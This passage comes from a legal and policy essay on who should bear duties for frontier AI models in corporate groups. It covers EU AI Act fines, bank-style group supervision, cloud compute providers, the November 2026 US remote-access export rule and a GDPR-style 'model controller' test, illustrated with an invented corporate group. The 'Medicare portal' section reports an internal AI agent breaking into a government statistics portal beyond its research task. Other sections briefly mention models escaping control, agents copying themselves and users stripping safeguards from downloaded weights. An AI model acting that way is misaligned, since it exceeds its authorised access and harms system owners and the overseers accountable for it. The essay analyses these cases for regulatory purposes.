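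Read literally, Article 101 counts only the turnover of the company that provides the model. The drafters could have written "undertaking", as they did in Article 99. The EU also left this wording unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package.

The argument for counting the whole group is that fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a maximum based on a small subsidiary's sales may not deter a very large parent. The July amendments also show that an undertaking in the AI Act can be more than one company. The new Article 75 gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, sole charge of most AI systems when the same provider, or "providers forming part of the same undertaking", developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. This wording is from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act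 by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The earlier text covered only cases where the same provider developed both, so P could have avoided the provision by having D build the model and W build the chatbot.

Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, reported that during the negotiations the European Parliament wanted the phrase "group of undertakings" and the Council, which represents national governments, wanted "same undertaking". Parliament's phrase would have suggested that each company in a group is a separate undertaking. The Council's phrase became law, and it fits the meaning of "undertaking" in competition law. This is a good reason to count group turnover under Article 99, but a weaker one under Article 101, which does not use the word "undertaking".

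The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets procedural rules for Article 101 but does not settle the question. It covers access to models, hearings and time limits, but not how to calculate turnover. It uses "undertakings" only in passages about the outside lawyers and experts who may read the Commission's file. It does refer to fining "a specific provider" for what "that provider" did, which slightly favours the literal reading.

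The Commission has been able to issue these fines only since August 2, 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and no court has interpreted the article. The text is more naturally read as meaning the provider's own turnover. But the Commission has an interest in arguing for the group's turnover, and the Court of Justice has often accepted such arguments in competition cases.

A group's branding could make the question less important. A company is also a provider if it has a model developed for it and places it on the market under its own name. If D trains a model and P sells it as P's product, P may be a provider itself, and the Commission could fine it directly.

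### A subsidiary with 80 million in a group with 3 billion

Suppose D has revenue of 80 million, P's whole group has revenue of 3 billion, and a dollar equals a euro.

| Rule | Counting D alone | Counting the group |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million test in California and New York | Not large | Large |
| Article 101, maximum fine | €15 million | €90 million |
| Article 99, maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million, or €2.4 million if D is a "small mid-cap" | €90 million |
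| EU competition law, maximum fine | €8 million | €300 million |

The American laws use the right-hand column, so D is a large developer if it has also crossed the computing threshold. But the fines do not increase with the group's size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in both states, which is 1.25% of D's revenue and about 0.03% of the group's.

Under Article 101, the €15 million figure applies to D because it is higher than 3% of D's turnover, which is €2.4 million. The same is true for any provider with turnover below €500 million. A €15 million fine would be nearly a fifth of D's yearly revenue but only 0.5% of the group's.

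If the maximum fine is based on group turnover, it rises to €90 million, more than D earns in a year. D could pay that only with P's help, and Article 101 does not require P to help. Competition law avoids this problem by making the parent jointly liable. If the Commission counts the group's turnover without a similar rule, it could impose a fine that it cannot collect.

Article 99 now limits the maximum fine for small mid-caps to the lower of the two figures, instead of the higher, for most breaches, which could help subsidiaries. Small mid-caps are firms too large to count as small or medium-sized under EU rules, but with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If D had 400 employees, it would qualify on its own, but not under the EU's usual method for measuring small firms,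 which adds the staff and turnover of linked companies. Article 101 has no such reduction.

### The banking model

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks because regulators supervise a bank as an institution. American banking law extends that supervision to the bank's parent. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company needs the Federal Reserve's approval to take control of a bank. The Federal Reserve then supervises the parent and its group together, an approach called consolidated supervision. Large holding companies must report accounts for the whole group and hold enough capital for its combined risks. Examiners can inspect the parent and its nonbank subsidiaries.

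Banking law also restricts what a parent can take out of its bank. A bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with similar transactions, generally cannot exceed 10% of the bank's capital, or 20% for all affiliates combined. The terms must be at least as good for the bank as market terms. The parent must also act as a "source of strength", able to put money into the bank when the bank is in trouble. The Federal Reserve had long expected this, and Congress made it a statutory duty in 2010.

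The failure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed why regulators want to see the whole group. BCCI had a holding company in Luxembourg, one main bank there and another in the Cayman Islands, and it ran much of its business from London. No single supervisor oversaw all of it, which helped its managers hide losses and fraud until regulators shut it down in July 1991. Later that year Congress tightened the rules for foreign banks entering the United States, generally requiring that a home regulator supervise the whole group.

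A similar law for AI would require P to register before it took control of D, and to report the computing power and research spending of the whole group. The training run and budget split between D and W would then appear in one report. P would also have to notify the regulator before moving weights or safety staff out of D, and keep D able to pay its fines and damages.

Bank-style supervision has limits. Bank supervisors rely on capital, which accountants know how to measure, but there is no equivalent measure of an AI group's safety. This kind of supervision requires a large staff of examiners, and few governments have many people who understand frontier models. It also does not prevent every failure. Citigroup was a supervised holding company in 2008 and still needed $45 billion of public money.

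### Objections to holding the parent responsible

A parent may know nothing about AI. P could be a family holding company or a rocket maker whose directors cannot judge a safety test. If the law required P to write the technical reports, D's staff would probably write them and P would sign them.

But P can be responsible without doing the technical work. The law could leave testing and reporting with D, and require P to fund that work, refrain from overruling it, and pay for an accident if D cannot. P's directors can understand a budget without technical knowledge, and the risk of having to pay gives them a reason to hire someone who understands the models. This arrangement is better at ensuring payment than at assigning blame, because a careful parent deceived by its subsidiary would still have to pay. Competition law lets a parent show that it had no decisive influence, but so few succeed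 that a legislature wanting a real defence for careful parents would have to write one.

Another objection is that investors will stay away if owners are responsible for accidents, which would hurt laboratories that need a rich backer. The usual reply is that the rule applies to whoever controls the developer, and that people who simply buy P's shares keep their limited liability.

That distinction does not always protect financial investors. In 2021 the Court of Justice upheld a decision that made Goldman Sachs jointly liable for €37.3 million, because one of its funds had controlled a cable maker that took part in a cartel. In banking, many investors keep their stakes small and promise the Federal Reserve that they will stay passive, so that they do not become holding companies. Banks still attract money under these rules, so the fear that investment will dry up looks exaggerated. However,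 some investors who could have supervised a laboratory may choose to stay passive.

If P is in Beijing or Abu Dhabi and owns nothing in New York except D, a judgment against P may be worth very little. A government can still set conditions on access to its market. The AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, and New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed its ownership statement. A legislature could also require a guarantee from the parent, backed by money held locally.

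Banking regulators have used a similar method. Since 2016 the Federal Reserve has required foreign banks with at least $50 billion of American assets outside their branches to place their American subsidiaries under a single American holding company with its own capital. American export rules for AI chips already depend partly on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. But these measures work only on a parent that wants to do business in the country, so they would put little pressure on a foreign group that publishes its weights for free download and has no sales or staff in New York.

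## The case for the owner of the computing power

Even a foreign group with no sales or staff in New York needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. Those chips have to be housed somewhere, and they use a great deal of electricity. Some researchers therefore want the law to impose duties on the firms that supply computing power, as well as on developers.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make this case in detail in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They call the firms "compute providers", most of which are cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, that rent out chips over the internet. A company that trains models on its own chips also counts, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal.

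The argument for holding the compute owner responsible starts from the hardware. An inspector can find a data center and count its chips, and a supplier can refuse to sell or rent them, but nobody can do the same with an algorithm or a copied file. Few firms make the most advanced chips, and few run data centers large enough for frontier training. One provider often serves several developers, so a regulator could learn about many developers from a few providers. Providers also know how much computing power each customer uses, so they could leave small customers alone.

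### From checking customers to cutting them off

Suppose a customer asks C, the cloud firm in the invented group, for 60,000 chips for three months. C would first check who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, as banks do in their "know your customer" checks before they open a company's account. C would then record how many chips the customer used and for how long.

If the law required developers to notify the government of large training runs, C could ask for proof of notice before letting a run begin. It could also compare its records with what the developer had declared. If a developer had declared several small models but seemed to be training one large one, C would ask for an explanation, might tell the regulator, and could slow or stop the work. Heim and colleagues would also require providers to protect their customers' models from theft, since the usual defences stop opportunistic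 hackers but not a determined foreign state.

Other proposals vary in strictness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checks on a customer's identity, beneficial owners, key staff and stated purpose. It also describes Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's idea that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes much stricter controls. Cloud companies would log all use and refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers, and governments could use the same system to enforce a pause in AI training.

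The American government has tried parts of this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A year later the Commerce Department published conditions for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). One requires the buyer to screen its customers rigorously, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

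### What a cloud company can see

A provider knows more about a developer's work than a regulator does, but much less than the developer's own engineers. It has names, payment details and the internet addresses from which people log in, though a determined customer can fake many of these. Its bills show how many chips the customer had and for how many hours, which is very hard to fake. Power use and traffic between machines can also help it recognise a large training run, which keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate and exchanges little data with the outside internet.

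A provider can probably tell from such records whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and roughly how many operations the work took. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on technical records from AI chips told AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data center, where machines and software vary more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

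The provider normally cannot see the customer's code or data, so it does not know what a model learned from, whether the model passed a safety test or what it can do. Some newer chips have a sealed area that might let a customer prove one fact, such as that it ran a required test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

A compute provider can close a customer's account in minutes, but it cannot separate one dangerous model from the customer's other work without inspecting what the customer is running.

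### Which company is the owner?

Heim and colleagues write as if one company usually both owns and operates a data center. In the financing arrangements behind frontier AI, the owner and the operator are often different companies, and there may also be a lender and a landlord.

| Company | What it has | What it could do about a dangerous training run |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The building and its power supply | Cut the power, probably to every tenant at once |
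| Special-purpose vehicle | Legal title to the chips | End the lease, if the contract allows it |
| Lender | A claim on the chips if the debt goes unpaid | Seize the chips, but only after a default |
| Cloud operator | The staff and software that run the chips | Check customers, keep records, close an account |
| Tenant | The right to use the chips | Stop the run |

The case for compute providers depends almost entirely on what the operator can see and do. A company can own a chip without knowing who is logged in to it. If a law put the duties on the "owner" without further detail, they might fall on a legal entity with no employees, which would have to pay the operator to carry them out.

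Unlike D, the owner has property worth billions of dollars that could help compensate victims. But lenders usually have first claim on the chips, so victims would be paid only from what was left.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States now puts duties on suppliers of computing power abroad, for reasons of national security rather than AI safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips are going. BIS restated this existing requirement in June 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

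In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the position that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent access to them in Malaysia. The issue became urgent in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

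BIS then issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule took effect on November 19 and added section 744.24 to the export regulations.

The rule controls the movement of chips, not the rental of computing power. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, and related software and technology, if it knows that they will go into a data center anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in one of some twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application case by case.

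In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller cannot avoid it by refusing to ask. BIS also expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries own any part of them, directly or indirectly.

At the time of sale, the company sending the chips is responsible for applying for a licence. If a data center takes on its first Chinese customer years later and starts providing computing power above the threshold, the rule treats this as a change of use, and the chips' owner, the data center's operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

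Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue serving them without one may face restrictions on future exports.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting large numbers of chips in Malaysia for this purpose. The exemption is hard to enforce because the same chips could also train a language model, so the data center's operator has to know what the chips are doing as well as who is renting them.

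A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen therefore counts as Chinese, even if its own staff, bank and contracts are all in Singapore. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule instead uses the share of the customer that Chinese investors own.

The parent's location can also help a company. Another part of the new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is higher. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt as long as BIS receives monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

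### The threshold in chips

The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, an analysis of an earlier rule, equated 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each, which is about the rating of an Nvidia H100. At that rating, the threshold is about 760 H100s. A data center with newer chips would reach it with fewer.

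A customer at the BIS threshold of 760 H100s could not train a frontier model, by California's definition, before its chips were obsolete. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, working at 34% of their top speed. That is 5.4 million chip-days, so 760 chips would need more than 19 years. A calculation from the H100's rated speed, again at 34%, gives about 12 years.

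The threshold makes more sense given that BIS wants to prevent the running of advanced models as well as their training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. In 90 days, 760 H100s could also do about 2 × 10^24 operations, which is enough to adapt an existing model or train a smaller one.

A customer cannot avoid the threshold by renting from several linked data centers. Data centers are "linked" if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. If two linked sites each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company, the total is about 12.6 million TPP and the rule applies, though neither site would reach the threshold alone. Unlinked sites apparently count separately, so the customer could rent 700 chips from each of two such sites and stay below the threshold.

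### Early reactions

Morrison Foerster suggested that industry raise the threshold and the method of adding sites together with BIS before comments close on January 19, 2027. It also suggested that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. It called some of BIS's statements about the legal status of past data center deployments "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a reason to contest those statements.

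John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The House has also passed a bill that would go further than licensing the chips by extending export controls to remote access.

BIS issued the rule on the instructions of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and its announcement attributed the text to them (BIS, 2026). Stan reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told reporters this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS did not write. BIS will still have to process the applications and decide how to apply terms such as "linked".

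### V and C under the rule

Suppose C's data center is in Malaysia and D does not need all of V's chips. C rents 1,000 spare H100s to a Singapore firm whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Those chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the new use needs a licence. V owns the chips, but only C may know who the customers are. The rule mentions both the owner and the operator and does not rank them, so V and C would be wise to agree in their contract who checks customers and who applies for licences. V's lenders would probably insist on this, because restrictions on V could reduce the value of their security.

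V's ownership could have mattered under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. The rule limited how much of its computing power an approved company could place in certain countries, counting chips owned by the company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the text on CustomsMobile. V's chips would have counted as P's only if owning half of V made P its parent. The November threshold depends on what a data center supplies, so V's ownership does not affect the count.

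The proposals for compute providers would also help with the split training run that could leave a model with no frontier developer in California. If D and W both used V's chips, C would have records of both stages. If C had also checked who owned its customers, it could add up the computing power used in both stages and report the total. If W rented from another cloud company, C would see only D's stage.

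C could also help when a model escapes its operators' control, because a law could require C's engineers to tell D and the regulator immediately.

### Objections and replies

Monitoring computing power is useful only while dangerous abilities require a lot of it. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers improvements that come after training, such as letting a model work longer on each problem. A provider could in principle look for customers using unusual amounts of computing power to run a model, perhaps to search software for security flaws. But so many customers may use models heavily for ordinary work that the dangerous ones would not stand out.

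Heim and colleagues reply that governments should keep revising the threshold and add other warning signs, such as training on biological data. This is a good answer for the leading laboratories, which need enormous data centers to serve their customers even if they use little computing power in training. But it is weak for a small group with a few hundred chips, because to find that group, providers would have to investigate thousands of customers whom the original proposal was designed to leave alone.

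Developers could also divide a run among several providers. If a developer rented 60,000 H100s from each of three cloud companies in turn, for 30 days each, each company would record only about a third of 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers measure the rate of use as well as the total, because each company could see that the customer had enough chips to reach the threshold in 90 days. They also want providers to share information with one another.

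Renting 20,000 chips from each company at the same time would be harder to spot, since it lowers both figures. Training across distant sites is technically harder, but a customer might accept that to avoid detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that software for recognising training runs becomes less accurate when a run is split across providers, and that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are trying to hide. Banks have long had a similar problem with customers who break one large deposit into several small ones.

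Privacy is another concern. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has argued that requiring cloud companies to check their customers would conflict with privacy rules, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme covers only a few very large customers, nearly all of them companies, while laws such as the GDPR mainly protect individuals. Providers could also keep most records to themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

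Trade secrets remain a problem. A cloud company may compete with its customers, as Google does with Anthropic, and its records would let it see when a rival was training a model and how large the run was. Heim and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, that provider and developer might agree on false reports because both make money from faster progress. They suggest outside inspection, a scheme for whistleblowers and rules to keep the provider independent. C would need some of these safeguards too, because it could lose its biggest customer by reporting D.

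Customers might also move to countries without such rules. Heim and colleagues consider supplying advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme, which would work as long as the United States and its allies control the manufacture of those chips. BIS has already threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule.

C's strongest complaint would be that it did not design D's model. Heim and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and to banks, which report suspicious payments. An airline does not normally have to pay for what a properly checked passenger does after landing. The comparison is a good reason to make C check its customers, keep records, report suspicious activity and cut off access, but a poor one to make C or V pay for harm caused by a model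 that neither could examine.

Cutting off access may also come too late. If D or a thief has already copied the weights to another cloud company's machines, the model can keep running there after C closes D's account.

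## The case for whoever controls the model

A thief who copies D's weights needs only rented chips to run the model. D trained it, P paid for the training and V owns the chips D used, but none of them can change the thief's copy or switch it off. The last of the four main answers therefore puts the duties on whoever can change, deploy, monitor or withdraw the model, regardless of who owns the shares or the chips.

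A duty achieves little if the company that owes it lacks the power to fulfil it. D can hold back an unsafe model only while it controls the model's release, and a company can report an accident promptly only if it can see what the model is doing. Ownership is a poor guide to who has these powers. W may own the weights without employing anyone who could retrain them. A large firm can gain control of a start-up's model without buying any shares, by licensing the model and hiring the people who built it.

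No AI statute yet uses the term "model controller". A statute that did would have to deal with the fact that several companies often hold parts of this control. In the invented group, the division might look like this:

| Power | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Change the model | D, whose engineers can retrain the weights |
| Deploy it | D at home; S abroad, within its contract |
| Monitor it | S sees customers' requests, C sees how hard the machines are working, and D sees whatever they pass on |
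| Withdraw it | D or W by ending access, C by switching off the machines |

### Controllers in data protection law

European data protection law already assigns duties this way. The GDPR puts most of its duties on the "controller", the person or body that "determines the purposes and means" of handling personal data, no matter who owns the computers. A company that handles the data only on a controller's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties. If a shop hires a payroll firm, the shop is the controller of its employees' data and the firm is a processor. But if the firm starts selling the employees' addresses to advertisers, it becomes a controller for that use, regardless of its contract with the shop.

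Bodies that decide together why and how personal data is processed are joint controllers. They must agree on who does what, but their agreement does not limit the rights of outsiders. An employee can bring a request to any of them. If several are responsible for the same harm, the employee can claim full compensation from any one of them, which can then recover the others' shares.

The Court of Justice has read "jointly" broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it held that a German training company was a joint controller with Facebook because it ran a fan page there and chose the criteria for its visitor statistics, although it never saw the visitors' personal data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), it held that an online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with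 the data afterwards.

Under a similar rule for AI, D would answer for training and testing, and C for what only C can see or stop. The rule would also limit P's responsibility. Any parent can direct its subsidiary, so a loose definition of control would cover every parent and have the same effect as a rule that holds parents responsible. If control means making the decisions, P is a joint controller when it chooses what D trains and when D releases it, but not when it merely owns the shares.

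### Providers and modifiers under the AI Act

The AI Act defines "provider" partly by control, since a company can be the provider of a model that another company built for it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to a website hosted by another company is still the provider. When a consortium has several organisations build a model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator.

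Both examples depend on the power to deploy. The power to change a model matters when another company alters it after release. The Act does not specify when that company becomes the provider of the altered model. In the European Commission's view, it does so only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the alteration took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks.

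Modifiers often cannot apply this test, because developers keep their operation counts secret. If a modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the Act's own threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. If the original model took 8 × 10^25 operations, a modifier that knew this could use about 2.7 × 10^25 before becoming a provider, eight times as much as one that did not know, so the developer's secrecy puts more duties on its customers.

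A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models, including safety evaluations and incident reporting.

The Commission's test handles the training run split between D and W better than California's definition, which could leave the model with no frontier developer. W's 4 × 10^25 operations are half of D's 8 × 10^25, so the test makes W the provider if W acts for itself. If W acts on D's behalf, it is not a separate modifier, and D remains the provider.

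W could avoid the limit by working in smaller steps. Four rounds of 2 × 10^25 operations, each a quarter of D's pretraining run, would together equal the whole run. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether to add such rounds together. It also notes that the guidelines stress responsibility over a model's whole life cycle, which is a reason to add them.

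As of April 2026, the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third test, in firmer terms than the guidelines, where it is only indicative. The Commission intends most fine-tuning to fall below one-third. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A separate rule covers AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. A third party whose change makes a system high-risk may become its new provider, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. That rule depends on the result of the change, not on the computing power used to make it.

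### New York's renewal rule

One disclosure rule in New York's law covers ownership of the model itself. A large frontier developer must renew its ownership statement every two years, and sooner if the reported information changes materially or if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred", according to the text the New York State Senate publishes.

The rule depends on ownership, but control can change without a change in ownership. If W sells the weights to an outside buyer, X, D must file again. If W instead grants X a 20-year exclusive licence to retrain, sell and withdraw the model, X has nearly all the control, but W still owns the weights. D must then file again only if the licence counts as a material change to the information in its statement.

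Even after a sale, the safety duties do not move with the model, because X bought it and did not train it.

### Weights in one company, engineers in another

Under a control test, W's responsibility would depend on what it does rather than on its legal title. If W only holds the weights in its name while D trains, tests and releases the model, D is the controller. If W also decides which distributors may sell the model abroad, W controls that part of the business and should answer for decisions such as supplying a distributor that ignores misuse.

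The AI Act is less clear here. D would be the provider if it released the model, but W could be the provider if it had D build the model and then sold it under W's name. None of the Commission's examples of providers involves sister companies. P's lawyers therefore have some freedom to choose which subsidiary faces the fines, and they would probably choose the one with less money.

### A licensed model on a cloud company's machines

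Suppose C gets a licence to run D's model on its own machines and sell access to its cloud customers. By analogy with the Commission's website example, D would remain the provider. D can still retrain the model, but C is better placed to notice a customer using it to attack a hospital and cut that customer off.

Under a joint-control rule, C would have to report what it sees. C may have promised its customers that it would not read their requests, and they would lose some privacy if a law overrode that promise. A narrower duty might cover only what C learns through its ordinary security checks.

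Customers sometimes also adapt a model by sending training data to D, which adjusts the weights and keeps them. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the change. The customer never holds the weights, so D probably remains responsible. The footnote is the closest the EU's guidance comes to a rule about the model controller.

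### Weights anyone can download

A simple control test would free D from further duties once it published its weights, because it would no longer control the copies. This would perversely reward D for the one decision that nobody can reverse. A better rule would treat publication as D's last act of control and require D to test the model beforehand, taking into account how people could misuse it once D no longer controls it.

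The AI Act partly does this. It exempts developers of freely licensed models from some paperwork, unless the models pose systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but this does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

Each person who downloads a model's weights controls a copy. They can often remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, far below the one-third limit. The Commission could argue that they are still a provider, because the change significantly increases systemic risk. In practice, a regulator could pursue a company that sold such a version, but it could hardly find everyone who made one at home.

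### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had developed the agent and was running it, so it held all four powers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

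OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email the next afternoon. If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had covered this kind of incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 15.

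Control has to mean the power to set an agent's limits, watch it and stop it, because a test that required control at the moment of harm would excuse a developer exactly when its safeguards failed. OpenAI had that power, even though it gave the agent a research task, did not tell it to break into anything, and had a security team that may not have known for weeks. The company that owned the chips, whichever it was, did not have that power.

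The government's own inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, reached a similar view. It found that AI developers can see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else, and that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

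The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. One recommendation is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the offence would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent the harm.

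That wording bases liability on developing the model rather than controlling it. In the Medicare case, both tests point to OpenAI. But suppose a customer downloads a published model, removes its safeguards and lets it act freely on a government website. The developer might show that it took reasonable steps, and the offence would not apply to the customer unless the customer's changes counted as developing the model. A control test would apply to the customer directly.

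The control test also covers a gap in the AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research and development before release. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased research agent might fall outside the Act until it hurt someone, but the control test would still make its controller responsible for it.

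### Agents with no clear human controller

The GDPR defines the controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, but that party is harder to identify when an AI agent is involved. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means and can recruit other AI systems to help, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

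*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an invented case in which a man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

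Arbel and colleagues distinguish the problem of "thin" identity, tying each action of an AI to a responsible human, from that of "thick" identity, picking out one AI actor with stable goals that the law can usefully punish. They want thick identity because people will often be unable to supervise agents closely enough for human liability to be sufficient.

They propose to solve both with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. AI systems would run the company, but identifiable humans would own it. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Its owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. A contract or a transfer of the company's money would be legally valid only if it carried the certificate. Anyone could trace the transaction to the owner, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

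Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its AI managers would therefore share access only with systems whose goals matched their own. A-corps that shared access carelessly would waste their resources and fail, and the survivors would behave like single actors that respond to fines. This prediction comes from economic theory and assumes that agents cannot easily get computing power any other way.

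The certificate is best suited to contracts and payments. The agent in the Medicare case needed no contract to break into the portal, so a certificate would not have identified it. A-corps could also create more judgment-proof companies. If D put each of its agents in a separate A-corp with $10,000 in the bank, victims would know whom to sue but would collect almost nothing. The law would also need to require minimum capital or insurance, or give victims a claim against the owner.

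Other agents may lose their owners altogether. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that finds articles, sends them out, collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, it could keep running. Some owners might cut their ties to an agent on purpose, because the state cannot easily tax income that belongs to nobody.

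Fagan applies two old rules of property law to decide who should own such "orphan" systems and what they produce. Under accession, a new thing belongs to the owner of what it came from, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If someone can trace an agent to its originator, the originator owns the agent and its output. If nobody can, and the software is on a server that only one person uses, that person owns it. If it runs in a large company's cloud, it belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it, as under the rule of first possession for wild animals. If taking custody would cost more than the agent is worth, the state or a charity could pay a bounty.

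Fagan mainly wants to keep ownerless AI from distorting markets, but his rules would also give it a controller. They work best for an AI that runs a profitable business, such as a newsletter. Few people would volunteer to own an agent that had just emptied a hospital's bank account, unless the law shielded them from claims over what it did before they took ownership.

### Shared, hidden and contractual control

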